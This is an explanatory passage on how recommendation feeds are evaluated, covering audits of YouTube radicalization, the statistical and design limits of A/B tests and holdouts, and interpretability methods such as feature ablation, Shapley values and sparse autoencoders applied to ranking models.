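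- One always took the top video in the sidebar.
- One chose at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- One chose at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The difference between what the real user watched and what a rule-following bot watched gives an estimate of how much the user's own choices contributed. If the user's videos had an average partisanship score of 0.20 and the bot's had 0.12, the user's choices would account for the remaining 0.08.

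On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users. The difference was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After they had watched about 30 moderate videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

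This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were generally pulling people towards extremes in early 2023. It can't show what happened before 2019, when YouTube changed its system to reduce borderline content. The histories came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had also been recommending videos to these users for years, so what the study counts as a user's preference may partly result from earlier recommendations.

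Results from other platforms are mixed. In Kalra's experiment, showing people random posts reduced their exposure to toxic content by 27%, which suggests that the normal ranking had been showing them more of it. But people also used the app 35% less. If the 27% measures the number of toxic posts seen rather than their share of the feed, the drop in usage could account for all of it. Users most interested in toxic posts went looking for what the random feed no longer showed them, and people in the experiment shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they did see. Changing the ranking therefore reduced sharing of toxic posts by less than it reduced exposure.

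## Why experiments do not fully predict the effect of a change

When engineers can't predict how people will react to a change, they measure the reaction with an A/B test. The test randomly assigns people to the old or new version, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and a large difference between them probably comes from the change.

Platforms rely heavily on experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that Meta runs hundreds of thousands. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

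### Most ideas fail

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published estimates of how many tested ideas improve the metric a company cares about. The years below refer to the sources of the estimates.

| Company | Ideas that worked | Apparent successes that are probably false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft (2009) | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing (2014) | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix (2007–2020) | 10% | 22.0% |
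| Airbnb search (2022) | 8% | 26.4% |

The share of apparent successes that are false depends on how many of the tested ideas work. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them work. Tests usually have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size the team is looking for, so they find 80 of the 100. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 2.5% of the 900 ideas that don't work will also look like improvements by chance, which adds about 22. About 22% of the 102 apparent successes are therefore false.

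People who knew the product well had thought most of these ideas were worth building, so the figures suggest that they are poor at predicting which ideas will work. They also underrate good ideas. The best revenue-raising idea in Bing's history increased revenue by 12%, but nobody recognized its value until it was tested.

The rates make the problem look a little worse than it is. An idea that "fails" often has no measurable effect rather than a harmful one, and easy testing encourages engineers to try ideas that are unlikely to work. Testing can also be profitable even when few ideas succeed. At Airbnb, 20 of 250 ideas for improving search worked, and those 20 together raised the share of visitors who booked by 6%, according to AB Tasty, which sells testing software.

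### Better offline, no better live

A better offline metric doesn't guarantee a better result with users. In 2019 Bernardi and colleagues reviewed about 150 machine-learning applications at Booking.com. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of their paper, lists as one lesson that a model's performance is not the same as business performance. According to Daily Dose of DS, a machine-learning newsletter, improving a model's accuracy often failed to improve the business metric it was supposed to affect.

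One reason is value saturation. According to Machine Learning at Scale, improving a model stops bringing in more business after a certain point. If a traveller already sees the right hotel in second place, moving it to first may not sell another room. Another reason is segment saturation, which occurs when the old and new models give nearly all users the same results. If only 5% of users get different results, and bookings among those users rise by 2%, total bookings rise by just 0.1%.

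Offline metrics can still be useful. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one model for the German online shop OTTO with a setting that could favour either clicks or orders. In 2024 they gave five groups of users different settings for two weeks and recorded 26.5 million impressions. Their main offline metric was recall, or how often the item a shopper clicked next was among the model's top 20. Settings with 1% better recall produced a 0.9% higher click rate but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. Sales still rose overall, but an engineer who looked only at recall would have missed the drop in purchases per click. All five groups used the same model, so the relationship may not hold for a new design.

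At the Brazilian food-delivery company iFood, by contrast, offline accuracy closely matched the live results in the three latest tests, according to *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (2025). Three tests aren't many, but iFood had the advantages of a narrow task (choosing between two collections of dishes or restaurants) and an evaluation sample designed to be unbiased.

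Offline improvements are also becoming easier to produce. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that design and run experiments on recommendation models. In about 25 days, they completed 636 experiments that changed a model, and 560 of the resulting models beat the offline baseline. According to the paper, this is not a success rate, because many experiments started from a version that already beat the baseline. The paper includes live results from five launch reviews. If agents can produce offline improvements this quickly, live tests may become the main bottleneck.

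### How many users a test needs

The effects that platforms look for are tiny. *SAGE* (2026) reports a test on job-search alerts in which a standard measure of ranking quality rose by 8.4% and the number of daily users by 0.12%. To detect effects this small, a company needs a great many people. Kohavi and colleagues give a simple formula for the number of users in each of two equal groups:

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

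Here *δ* is the smallest change the team wants to detect, and *σ*² is the variance of the metric, a measure of how much it differs from one user to the next. The 16 comes from the usual standards of 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. To meet both, *δ* must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. The standard error is *σ*√(2/*n*), so solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² × *σ*²/*δ*², or about 16*σ*²/*δ*².

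For an action that a share *p* of users take during the test, *σ*² is *p*(1 − *p*). If half of users like at least one post, *σ*² is 0.25. A relative change of 0.1% would move the share from 50% to 50.05%, so *δ* is 0.0005 and each group needs 16 × 0.25/0.0005² = 16 million users. For rarer actions, the numbers are much larger:

| Users who take the action | To detect a 0.1% change | To detect a 1% change | To detect a 10% change |
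| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (liking a post) | 16 million | 160,000 | 1,600 |
| 5% (sharing a post) | 304 million | 3 million | 30,400 |
| 0.1% (reporting a post) | 16 billion | 160 million | 1.6 million |

No platform could detect a 0.1% change in reports this way, because each group would need about twice as many people as there are on Earth. Detecting even a 1% rise would require 320 million users in total. Engineers can reduce the number of users needed by adjusting for how each person behaved before the test, but that helps less with an action most people have never taken. A two-week test can therefore show that a new formula brings in more likes while providing almost no information about a small rise in reports, threats or other rare events.

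### Effects that take months

Some changes look good for two weeks because people haven't yet had time to react. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness" on Google's search page, which is when people gradually become less likely to interact with ads. When a company shows more ads, it has to use worse ones. People learn that the ads aren't worth looking at, and then ignore the good ones too. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 4% in the first week, but over the next few months people become 7% less likely to click on any ad. Clicks end up at 1.04 × 0.93 = 0.967 of their old level, a loss of about 3%. According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post on this research, the work led Google to cut advertising on mobile devices by half.

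Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook sent people only relevant notifications. Time spent on the app fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. If Facebook had stopped the test early, it would have kept sending the extra notifications. On Instagram, engineers began choosing notifications by how much each would change the user's behaviour, instead of how likely the user was to click. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram then sent far fewer notifications with no loss of engagement.

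Two other reversals involved content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer penalties for things like clickbait. After a month they saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

Most people at the workshop thought such reversals were rare, and that published accounts exaggerate how common they are because a reversal makes a better story. Evidence from Netflix partly supports this view. Across 200 tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is too short to catch an effect like the one in Facebook's two-year experiment. Workshop participants also said reversals are more likely when a change affects content quality, such as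 how much clickbait people see.

Even if an effect doesn't reverse, its size can change a lot. Adding notification badges at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first but 2.5% in the long run. Other effects grow. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows a simple exponential curve, a two-week test will show only 29% of the final effect. Detecting that smaller effect takes nearly 12 times as many users as detecting the full one.

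Companies try to work around this by using a short-term metric to forecast the long-term one. This works best when the new change resembles the old ones. One workshop participant warned that the forecast can become unreliable when teams start targeting the short-term metric. For example, if people who are active on day seven have usually stayed active on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day seven. Activity on day seven will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60.

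### When users in different groups affect each other

A company wants to know what would happen if everyone got the new version, compared with everyone keeping the old one. An A/B test can measure this only if the people in one group don't affect those in the other, but people on a social network affect each other.

Suppose a new feed directly prompts each user to write one more comment a week. People also reply to their friends, so for every extra comment their friends write on average, they write another half. If everyone gets the new feed, each person writes two extra comments: one prompted by the feed, and one from replying to friends who each write two more. Now suppose a randomly chosen half of users get the feed, and everyone's friends are split evenly between the two groups. Users with the feed write 1.5 extra comments on average and the others write 0.5, so the experiment measures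 a difference of one comment, half the effect of giving everyone the feed.

| | New feed | Old feed | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has the same feed | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Half of users have each feed | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1 |

The test finds only half of the true effect, because users with the old feed also write more when their friends do.

Competition between creators can make an experiment overstate the effect of a change. Suppose a platform tests a boost on half of its creators, and their average views rise from 100 to 110. If people watch no more than before, the other creators' average views fall to 90. The boosted creators then get 22% more views than the others, but boosting all creators would not increase total views.

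Some platforms have kept a group of users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. But the tests measured only the effect on the people viewing the feed, not on the creators or friends whose posts they saw. If someone with a chronological feed comments less, a friend with the normal feed may get less out of posting, which would make the measured gap between the feeds too small.

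Engineers can reduce the problem by assigning whole groups of friends, or whole countries, to the same version. But most people have some friends outside any group engineers define, and a few dozen countries give much less precise results than millions of separate users.

### When both versions learn from the same data

Users who never interact can still affect each other through the models. Both versions in a test often train on the same pool of data, so each benefits from data from the other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

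This problem particularly affects tests of exploration. Suppose a new version shows more untested posts. This reduces clicks by 0.2 per 100 views, but the data it collects improves later recommendations. If everyone used the new version, its data would add 0.5 clicks, compared with 0.1 from the old version's data. Suppose also that half as much data brings half the benefit.

| Clicks per 100 views | New version | Old version | Difference |
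| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone uses the same version | 9.8 + 0.5 = 10.3 | 10.0 + 0.1 = 10.1 | +0.2 |
| Half-and-half test, shared data | 9.8 + 0.3 = 10.1 | 10.0 + 0.3 = 10.3 | −0.2 |
| Half-and-half test, separate data | 9.8 + 0.25 = 10.05 | 10.0 + 0.05 = 10.05 | 0 |

The new version is better, but the ordinary test shows it performing worse because its users bear the downside of the exploration, while users of the old version benefit without exploring. Training each version only on its own users' data removes half of the error in this example. The rest remains because each version now has half the data, which hurts the version that learns more from its data.

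Brennan and colleagues found evidence of this bias in a large live system. The new version boosted recently published items and was released in only some countries. People in the other countries also engaged more with recent items if their tastes overlapped with those of people in the boosted countries. The shared model had apparently learned which new items were good from the boosted countries' data. The researchers accept that comparing countries before and during the test is not fully rigorous, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

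In the simulations, the bias depended on which algorithms were compared. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly ten times. Separating the data, assigning similar users to the same version, and giving each group its own users and items all reduced the bias. Each method has a drawback. The last one, for instance, halves the number of items each version can recommend.

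### Harm that the average hides

The result of a test is usually an average, which can rise even if some users are worse off. Suppose a change raises activity by 0.2% for 99% of users and lowers it by 10% for the other 1%. The average rises by about 0.1%, so the change passes.

The earlier campaign to get people to bed is a real example of an average hiding a concentrated effect. If the whole 14.75% rise in late-night use came from the extra 16% of users who saw a reminder because of the bonus, each of them added about 92% of an average user's late-night use. For someone who needed the sleep, that is a much bigger effect than the 14.75% average.

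Even when an experiment includes enough people to detect harm to a small minority, the engineer has to know which minority to check. Detecting a 10% change in a common action takes only 1,600 users per group, and a small minority on a large platform includes far more people than that. But checking 1,000 different minorities would produce about 50 false alarms at the usual threshold, and a stricter threshold would miss some real harm. Instagram's engineers identified types of user who benefited less from recommendations and adjusted the scoring formula for them, but they published no figures on how well this worked.

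Short experiments underrepresent people who use the platform only occasionally. In a week-long test, somebody who opens the app daily is certain to be included, while somebody who opens it on one random day a month has about a 23% chance. If the platform has equal numbers of both, daily users make up 81% of the sample. A change that suits daily users but drives away occasional ones will therefore look better than it is.

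### When the gains don't add up

A platform may run thousands of tests at once and launch the winners. If each winner raised activity by 0.1% in its test, a hundred of them should together raise it by about 10%. The actual total is likely to be smaller, even if every test was run correctly.

Luck accounts for part of the gap. In the example with 1,000 ideas, suppose that the 100 good ones each add 0.1% and the rest do nothing. About 22 useless ideas pass the tests along with 80 good ones. A good idea is more likely to pass if its measured gain happens to be higher than its real gain. The winners' measured gains add up to nearly 11%, but their real gains add up to 8%. Kohavi and colleagues call this the winner's curse, and it gets much worse in small tests. With 20% power and a 10% success rate, more than half of the apparent successes are false.

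Real gains can overlap too. A better video model and a better notification might both fill the same spare ten minutes, so launching both gains little more than launching one. Changes can also interfere with each other. Instagram's engineers describe two experiments whose early effects combined "very poorly" within hours of launch, which led to a serious internal review. They had also seen many tests raise engagement at first, only for the gain to fade to nothing, sometimes over more than a month. Instagram now requires engineers to repeat a successful test on larger and larger groups before launching the change. This removes many lucky results, but it can't show how a change will combine with one that another team launches next month.

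To measure the combined effect of many changes, companies use a **holdout**, a randomly chosen group of users who don't receive them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook used one to measure the combined long-term effect of many experiments. Suppose 20 launches in a year each showed a gain of 0.2%, for an expected total of about 4%. If other users are 2.5% more active than the holdout at the end of the year, more than a third of the expected gain is missing.

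The holdout won't show which launches failed to deliver. That would require a separate holdout for each team or big change, and every one keeps some users on an older product and gives engineers another version to maintain. A holdout lasts long enough to catch slow effects, but it still has the other limitations of experiments. Its users see posts that creators made for the new formula, their friends have the new version, and their recommendations may come from models that learned from everyone. Even so, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are very valuable.

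### Publishing experiments instead of code

In 2022, before he bought Twitter, Elon Musk called for it to publish its algorithm. The engineer who led the introduction of Instagram's ranked feed in 2016 replied in Future, a magazine from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He thought publishing the code would reveal little, because a ranking model has billions of weights that interact in subtle ways. Companies learn how their systems behave by running experiments rather than by reading the models, so he argued that the public should see those experiments.

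He proposed two kinds of disclosure. The first covers how a company makes decisions: who approves a change, which metrics should rise, and which must not fall. A fuller version would list every experiment with its hypothesis, dates and outcome. The second covers the results. Companies can't publish everything each user did without violating users' privacy, so they could give the raw data to trusted auditors, let users volunteer their own data, or publish summaries, such as how much a change shifted views towards larger accounts.

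His own account of Instagram's experiment supports this. He writes that the experiment pointed to an "overwhelmingly improved experience" in every aspect of the app. Later in the essay, he says that interaction rose significantly but users' own ratings of their experience didn't change significantly. Someone outside the company might have given more weight to the ratings, but nobody can check which description is fairer without the results.

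Published experiments would give outsiders evidence about the effects of a change that they can't get from code. For example, they can't tell from X's published weights whether lowering the weight on replies reduced the number of arguments, but a test might show this. A full list of experiments would also prevent a company from publishing only its successes, and would let outsiders estimate how many of those successes were due to chance. The essay treats the full list as optional because it could reveal business secrets, but without it the published results could be quite misleading.

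If companies shared their experiment results, outsiders would receive the same flawed measurements that the companies have. A two-week test won't show the effect of a change over two years. If the test groups affected each other or shared training data, the results would contain errors that readers couldn't detect from a summary table, so companies would also have to disclose how they assigned users and trained the models. Outsiders could help most with finding harm to small groups of users, because they might check groups that the company hadn't considered. They would need detailed data to do this, which is the hardest kind to release safely.

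Code can answer other questions without an experiment, such as whether a filter for blocked accounts exists or whether one person's posts get special treatment. The engineer is probably right that experiments reveal more about a feed's effects on people than code does, if companies publish failed experiments and long holdouts as well as successful two-week tests.

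## What interpretability can show about a ranking model

An engineer can read part of the reason for a post's position exactly. The weighted score is a sum with one term per predicted action, so the gap between two posts' scores splits into the same terms. Here is that split for the political argument and the holiday photo in the first worked example:

| Predicted action | Argument | Photo | Difference |
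| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Reply | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| Hide | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.28 | +0.01 |

The argument ranks first because of its predicted replies. The calculation that shows this is exact, takes almost no computing power and works just as well with sixty terms. But it doesn't explain why the model gave the argument a 4% chance of a reply. To find out, engineers can change the model's inputs and see how the prediction changes, or examine the numbers inside the model.

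### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest method is **feature ablation**. An engineer replaces one feature with a neutral value, often zero, and runs the model again. If blanking out the user's past replies to this author lowers the forecast from 0.04 to 0.01, those replies contributed 0.03.

Zero isn't always a neutral value for a feature. For example, zero "days since the last visit" means the user visited today. Instead of using zero, *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick, 2019) replaces the feature's value with other possible values chosen at random and averages the results.

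**Permutation importance** tests a feature across a whole dataset. Engineers shuffle the feature's values among logged examples, so that each example gets a value from another one, and measure how much an offline metric changes. Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FORTE*, describe how Pinterest does this every day. Their score for a metric that should be high is:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{M_{\text{shuffled}} - M_{\text{original}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

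If shuffling a feature lowers a model's AUC from 80 to 76, the score is −5%, so the model relies on that feature quite heavily. A score near zero suggests that the model hardly uses the feature.

Neither method requires retraining, but a large model has many features to test. Pinterest used to run a separate job for each feature, and each job took 45 minutes with 3 million examples. Its software now keeps the original and shuffled data in memory and runs all the tests in one job. That made 300 tests 54 times faster, cutting the time from more than nine days to about four hours. The engineers also found that shuffling about 150,000 examples once was enough to rank the features reliably, though not to measure each one's importance accurately.

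### Dividing a forecast among the features

Ablation scores don't necessarily add up to the forecast, because a feature's effect can depend on the others. **Shapley values** solve this by starting with every feature hidden, revealing them one by one and recording how much each changes the forecast. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(\text{earlier features and } i) - v(\text{earlier features})\right]$$

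Here *n* is the number of features, and *v* is the forecast when the model has only the listed features. The values always add up to the difference between the full forecast and the forecast with every feature hidden.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a prediction for every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Engineers instead sample a limited number of orders in which to add the features. *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (2026) uses this approach on a model with thousands of features. Pinterest considers even sampling too computationally intensive to do every day.

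**Integrated gradients** also divides up the forecast, but uses the model's slopes. The engineer chooses a reference input *x′*, such as all zeros, and moves from it to the real input *x* in small steps. At each step, software calculates how steeply the forecast rises with each feature. Feature *i* gets:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

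Here *f* is the model's forecast, and *α* goes from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real one. Each step gives the slopes for all the features at once, so a few dozen steps may be enough however many features there are. But engineers need access to the model's internals, and a different reference input can give quite different results.

Methods for measuring feature importance often disagree about which features matter. *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) compares ablation, permutation and integrated gradients by retraining an advertising model on only the 15 to 100 features that each method ranked highest. The features ranked highest by permutation were the most useful, though this result is for one model.

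### Two features with the same information

Suppose a model predicts replies from two features. *R* is 1 if the user has replied to the author in the past month. *C* is 1 if the author is on the user's list of regular contacts, which another team builds from the same replies. In the logs, *R* and *C* are always equal, and half of the posts have both. Training has produced this model:

$$P(\text{reply}) = 0.02 + 0.08\,(R + C - RC)$$

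The forecast is 0.02 if both features are 0, and 0.10 if either or both are 1. Here is how much of the 0.10 forecast each method attributes to the features when both are 1:

| Method | *R* | *C* | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation (setting to 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zeros | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Drop in forecast after retraining without the feature | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

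An engineer who looks at the individual ablation scores might delete both features, since neither seems to do anything. The retrained model would then give every post the same forecast of 0.06. With the Shapley values, the engineer might keep both, since each gets half the credit. The right decision is to delete only one, but neither set of scores shows this. Shapley values describe how the current model arrives at a forecast, but an engineer deciding what to delete needs to know which features a retrained model could do without.

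The ablation scores also depend on the training run. Another run might produce 0.02 + 0.08*RC*, which gives the same forecast for every real post. Setting either feature to 0 would remove the full 0.08, so both would look essential. Shuffling has a related problem. It creates posts where *R* is 1 and *C* is 0, which never occur in real data, so the score depends partly on how the model treats them.

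*Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models* (2026) uses Shapley estimates because permutation importance underrates correlated features. This helps engineers avoid removing important features, but it doesn't help them find duplicates.

Pinterest's solution is to shuffle groups of features together. Arun and colleagues took 189 small groups of features that had each looked harmless to shuffle alone, and added them one at a time to the set being shuffled. Of the 176 groups that changed the result, 68 made the model less accurate when added. Shuffling all 189 together made predictions of one action more accurate but, by one measure, made click predictions worse.

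The engineers also used 20 random orderings of the groups to estimate each group's share of the combined effect. They could measure the total precisely but not the shares. For example, the model used one embedding in two places, and the estimated scores for the two copies were +0.080% and −0.050%, although both contained the same information.

Group tests still missed a problem in Pinterest's search model. Engineers found that 59 of its 111 features seemed unnecessary and prepared versions without 32, 48 and all 59 of them. All three versions passed the group tests and performed normally after retraining. In an A/B test, the version without 59 features made a secondary metric worse, so Pinterest launched the one without 48. The importance scores made it practical to remove 43% of the model's features by narrowing down what to test, but engineers couldn't tell from the scores how many features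 they could safely remove.

### Looking inside the model

Feature attribution is less useful for a model like X's transformer, which takes a user's raw history instead of hand-built features. An engineer can measure the influence of each past like, but a list of several hundred small contributions doesn't explain much. The alternative is to find out what the model's embeddings represent.

**Probing** tests whether an embedding contains a particular piece of information. For example, engineers could test whether user embeddings reveal who has a new baby. They would take a few thousand users for whom they already know the answer, train a simple model to predict it from the embeddings, and test the model on other users. If the model does much better than guessing, the embeddings contain that information.

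A probe uses little computing power, but someone has to decide what information to look for and collect labeled examples of it. Finding that information inside the ranking model doesn't show that the model uses it.

A **sparse autoencoder** looks for meaningful patterns without a list of questions. It is a small neural network that re-expresses an embedding using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. A common version calculates the activity of its units, *h*, from an embedding *x*, then uses *h* to rebuild the embedding as *x̂*:

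$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W'h + b'$$

Training chooses *W*, *b*, *W′* and *b′* to minimise the rebuilding error plus a penalty on total activity:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j h_j$$

A larger *λ* leaves fewer units active. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and an interest in cooking points in the direction (1, 0), football in (0, 1) and travel in (0.6, 0.8). A user with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) could be described as 0.6 of cooking plus 0.8 of football, for a total activity of 1.4, or as 1.0 of travel alone. The penalty favours the second description because its total activity is lower. A model can use overlapping directions like these to represent more interests than its embedding has numbers, which makes the individual numbers hard to interpret.

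The units have no names at first, so researchers usually show a language model the items that activate a unit most strongly and ask what the items have in common.

### How readable are the units?

*Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called RecSAE on four recommendation models of three types. The data covered groceries from Amazon, films from MovieLens, music from Last.fm and local businesses from Yelp. RecSAE turns an embedding of 64 numbers into 1,024 units, with eight active at a time. It found units for gluten-free baking mixes, *Star Trek* films and Nordic folk music, although the recommendation models had received only ID numbers, not descriptions.

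The researchers checked each label by having a language model use it to predict whether the unit would be active in ten new cases. For SASRec, a transformer trained on the grocery data, the predictions were right at least 80% of the time for 157 of the 1,004 distinct labels. Coin flips would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time, so perhaps 50 labels could have passed by luck.

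The same test on SASRec's original 64 numbers gave 10 good labels, which is also 16%. RecSAE found many more readable units here, but the proportion was no higher. On Yelp, RecSAE's proportion was higher, at 17% compared with 2% for SASRec's original numbers.

Three experts rated how well 100 labels matched their items, and the average rating was 3.89 out of 4. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose those labels from the ones that had passed the 80% test, so the rating doesn't show how well labels that hadn't passed match their items.

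Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) compared units with known categories in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*. They trained two transformers, GPTRec and BERT4Rec, on film and music data, then found the GPTRec unit whose activity correlated best with each film genre. The correlation averaged 0.44 across genres, but was 0.71 for horror and 0.29 for crime. The horror unit was active for 89% of horror films, and the drama unit for 37% of dramas.

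In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) looked for units that each represent a single concept. They used two simpler types of model on MovieLens and Last.fm data, and trained the autoencoder to preserve the models' predictions as well as their embeddings. In one model, the 50 films that most activated the comedy unit were all comedies, but only 52% of the top films for the crime unit were labelled as crime films. They also found a unit that responded to popular items of any genre.

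Genre labels can't show whether a unit matches the interests that drive people's choices. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, addressed this by creating artificial shoppers whose interests were known. They defined 75 types, such as dog lovers and new parents, and made each of 100,000 artificial users a mixture of two to six types. They had a language model write matching purchase histories, then trained a transformer on them.

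The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 types from the transformer's embeddings. It estimated each user's mixture of types less accurately, scoring 0.58 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect and no linear method could exceed 0.78. Real people are probably harder to model this way, because these users were designed to fit the theory.

Kozaczuk and colleagues also discuss a serious criticism from research on language models that autoencoders with partly random, untrained components sometimes did as well as fully trained ones. In Kozaczuk and colleagues' own tests, the fully trained version did better except when the embeddings were very small.

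### Does changing a unit change the recommendations?

A readable label could still describe something that the model barely uses. Researchers test this by **steering**, which means changing a unit's activity, rebuilding the embedding and letting the model make recommendations from it. Wang and colleagues multiplied each unit's activity in SASRec by −10 or 10. The table shows how often the unit's concept appeared in the top ten recommendations:

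| Data | Activity × −10 | Unchanged | Activity × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groceries | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| Films | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
| Music | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

All the changes went in the expected direction, and the presence of other concepts changed by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the units affect recommendations, but much weaker evidence that engineers can predict the size of the effect, since multiplying a unit's activity by ten raised its concept's presence by less than half.

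Steering also lowers ranking quality, because the rebuilt embedding is never quite the same as the original. Even with no units altered, using rebuilt embeddings lowered a standard measure of SASRec's ranking quality by 7% for films and 24% for music. A platform that works hard for gains of 0.1% would be unlikely to accept that. Engineers can avoid the loss by using the autoencoder only to study the model.

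The effects were much smaller in a fashion recommender. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, found six units associated with women's clothing. Increasing their activity by half raised the share of women's items among the recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving it lowered the share to 52%. The test covered 50 users with 50 recommendations each, so one percentage point is about 25 items. Both changes were in the right direction, but someone who had read the units' labels would probably have expected larger ones.

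Arviv and colleagues made Bob Dylan appear in the recommendations of people who mostly listened to metal, pop or electronic music by raising the value of one unit in his embedding. They describe these experiments as preliminary. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) also uses steering, to reduce a model's preference for popular items.

Results depend heavily on how researchers choose the unit. In *From Knots to Knobs* (2026), two ways of choosing units worked on one model, but one of them failed completely on another model because many concepts mapped to the same units. Language models have similar problems. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares one score for picking units with the effect of changing them. The score was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effect, and it had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the task. An engineer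 should therefore treat a label or a score as a guess until someone has altered the unit and measured the result.

### Explanations shown to users

An explanation such as "Because you watched baking videos" is meant for users, and a good one might help them choose or make them trust the app. Engineers need an explanation that describes what the model did accurately enough to help them predict what it will do after a change. *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) separates persuasiveness and user satisfaction from fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reveals the real mechanism.

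Many explanation systems aren't built to show accurately why a model recommended an item. According to *FIRE* (2025), researchers often train them to imitate customer reviews and judge them by how closely their wording matches. One system's explanation for a film was "this is a great movie", which might match a review well but doesn't show why the system chose the film. A close match may not even show that an explanation helps users, since *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) finds the link between such offline measures and people's understanding unclear.

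A company that claims its explanations are faithful should be able to show what happens when the stated reason disappears. Suppose an app recommends a sourdough video because the user watched baking videos. Engineers remove the baking videos from the user's history and run the model again:

- If the forecast falls from 0.12 to 0.03, while removing the same number of other videos lowers it only to 0.11, the explanation probably describes something the model used.
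- If both removals lower it to 0.11, the explanation may sound plausible but has little to do with the model's choice.

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) applies tests of this kind to a system that writes explanations to make recommendations more accurate. One test checks whether input changes that greatly alter a forecast also alter the explanation. The results were consistent with faithful explanations, but the paper warns that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

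The baking explanation could pass this test and still not help an engineer much. It describes one recommendation under the current model but doesn't show how the feed would change if the platform lowered the weight on watch time.

### What engineers gain

The best-supported benefit of interpretability is faster diagnosis. Meta, for example, reported halved debugging times for its advertising models. At Pinterest, engineers redesigned a model because it relied too much on past engagement and too little on the content of posts. Importance scores showed that the new model relied more on content, as intended, while an A/B test could show whether it performed better.

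Interpretability can also make edits safer. Pinterest's scores helped engineers remove eight features from a large ranking model, which cut its trainable parameters by 30% without a significant fall in clicks or saves. Because of entanglement, they still had to retrain the model and run a three-week A/B test. Editing a model through its internal units is much less proven. The autoencoder studies by Wang, Klenitskiy, Arviv, Alfasi, Kozaczuk and their colleagues all used public or artificial data and models far smaller than those of a major platform.

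The third benefit is finding information that a model shouldn't be using. Kozaczuk and colleagues applied their method to the purchases of about 5,000 American shoppers and used the labelled units to look for new parents and people who had moved house. The users they ranked highest were about five times as likely as average to have reported the event. An engineer could use this to discover that embeddings reveal something sensitive, then block the units responsible. But anyone else with access to the embeddings and some purchase histories could find new parents the same way. Blocking a unit may not remove the information, since other units can contain traces of it.

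### What an explanation of one model leaves out

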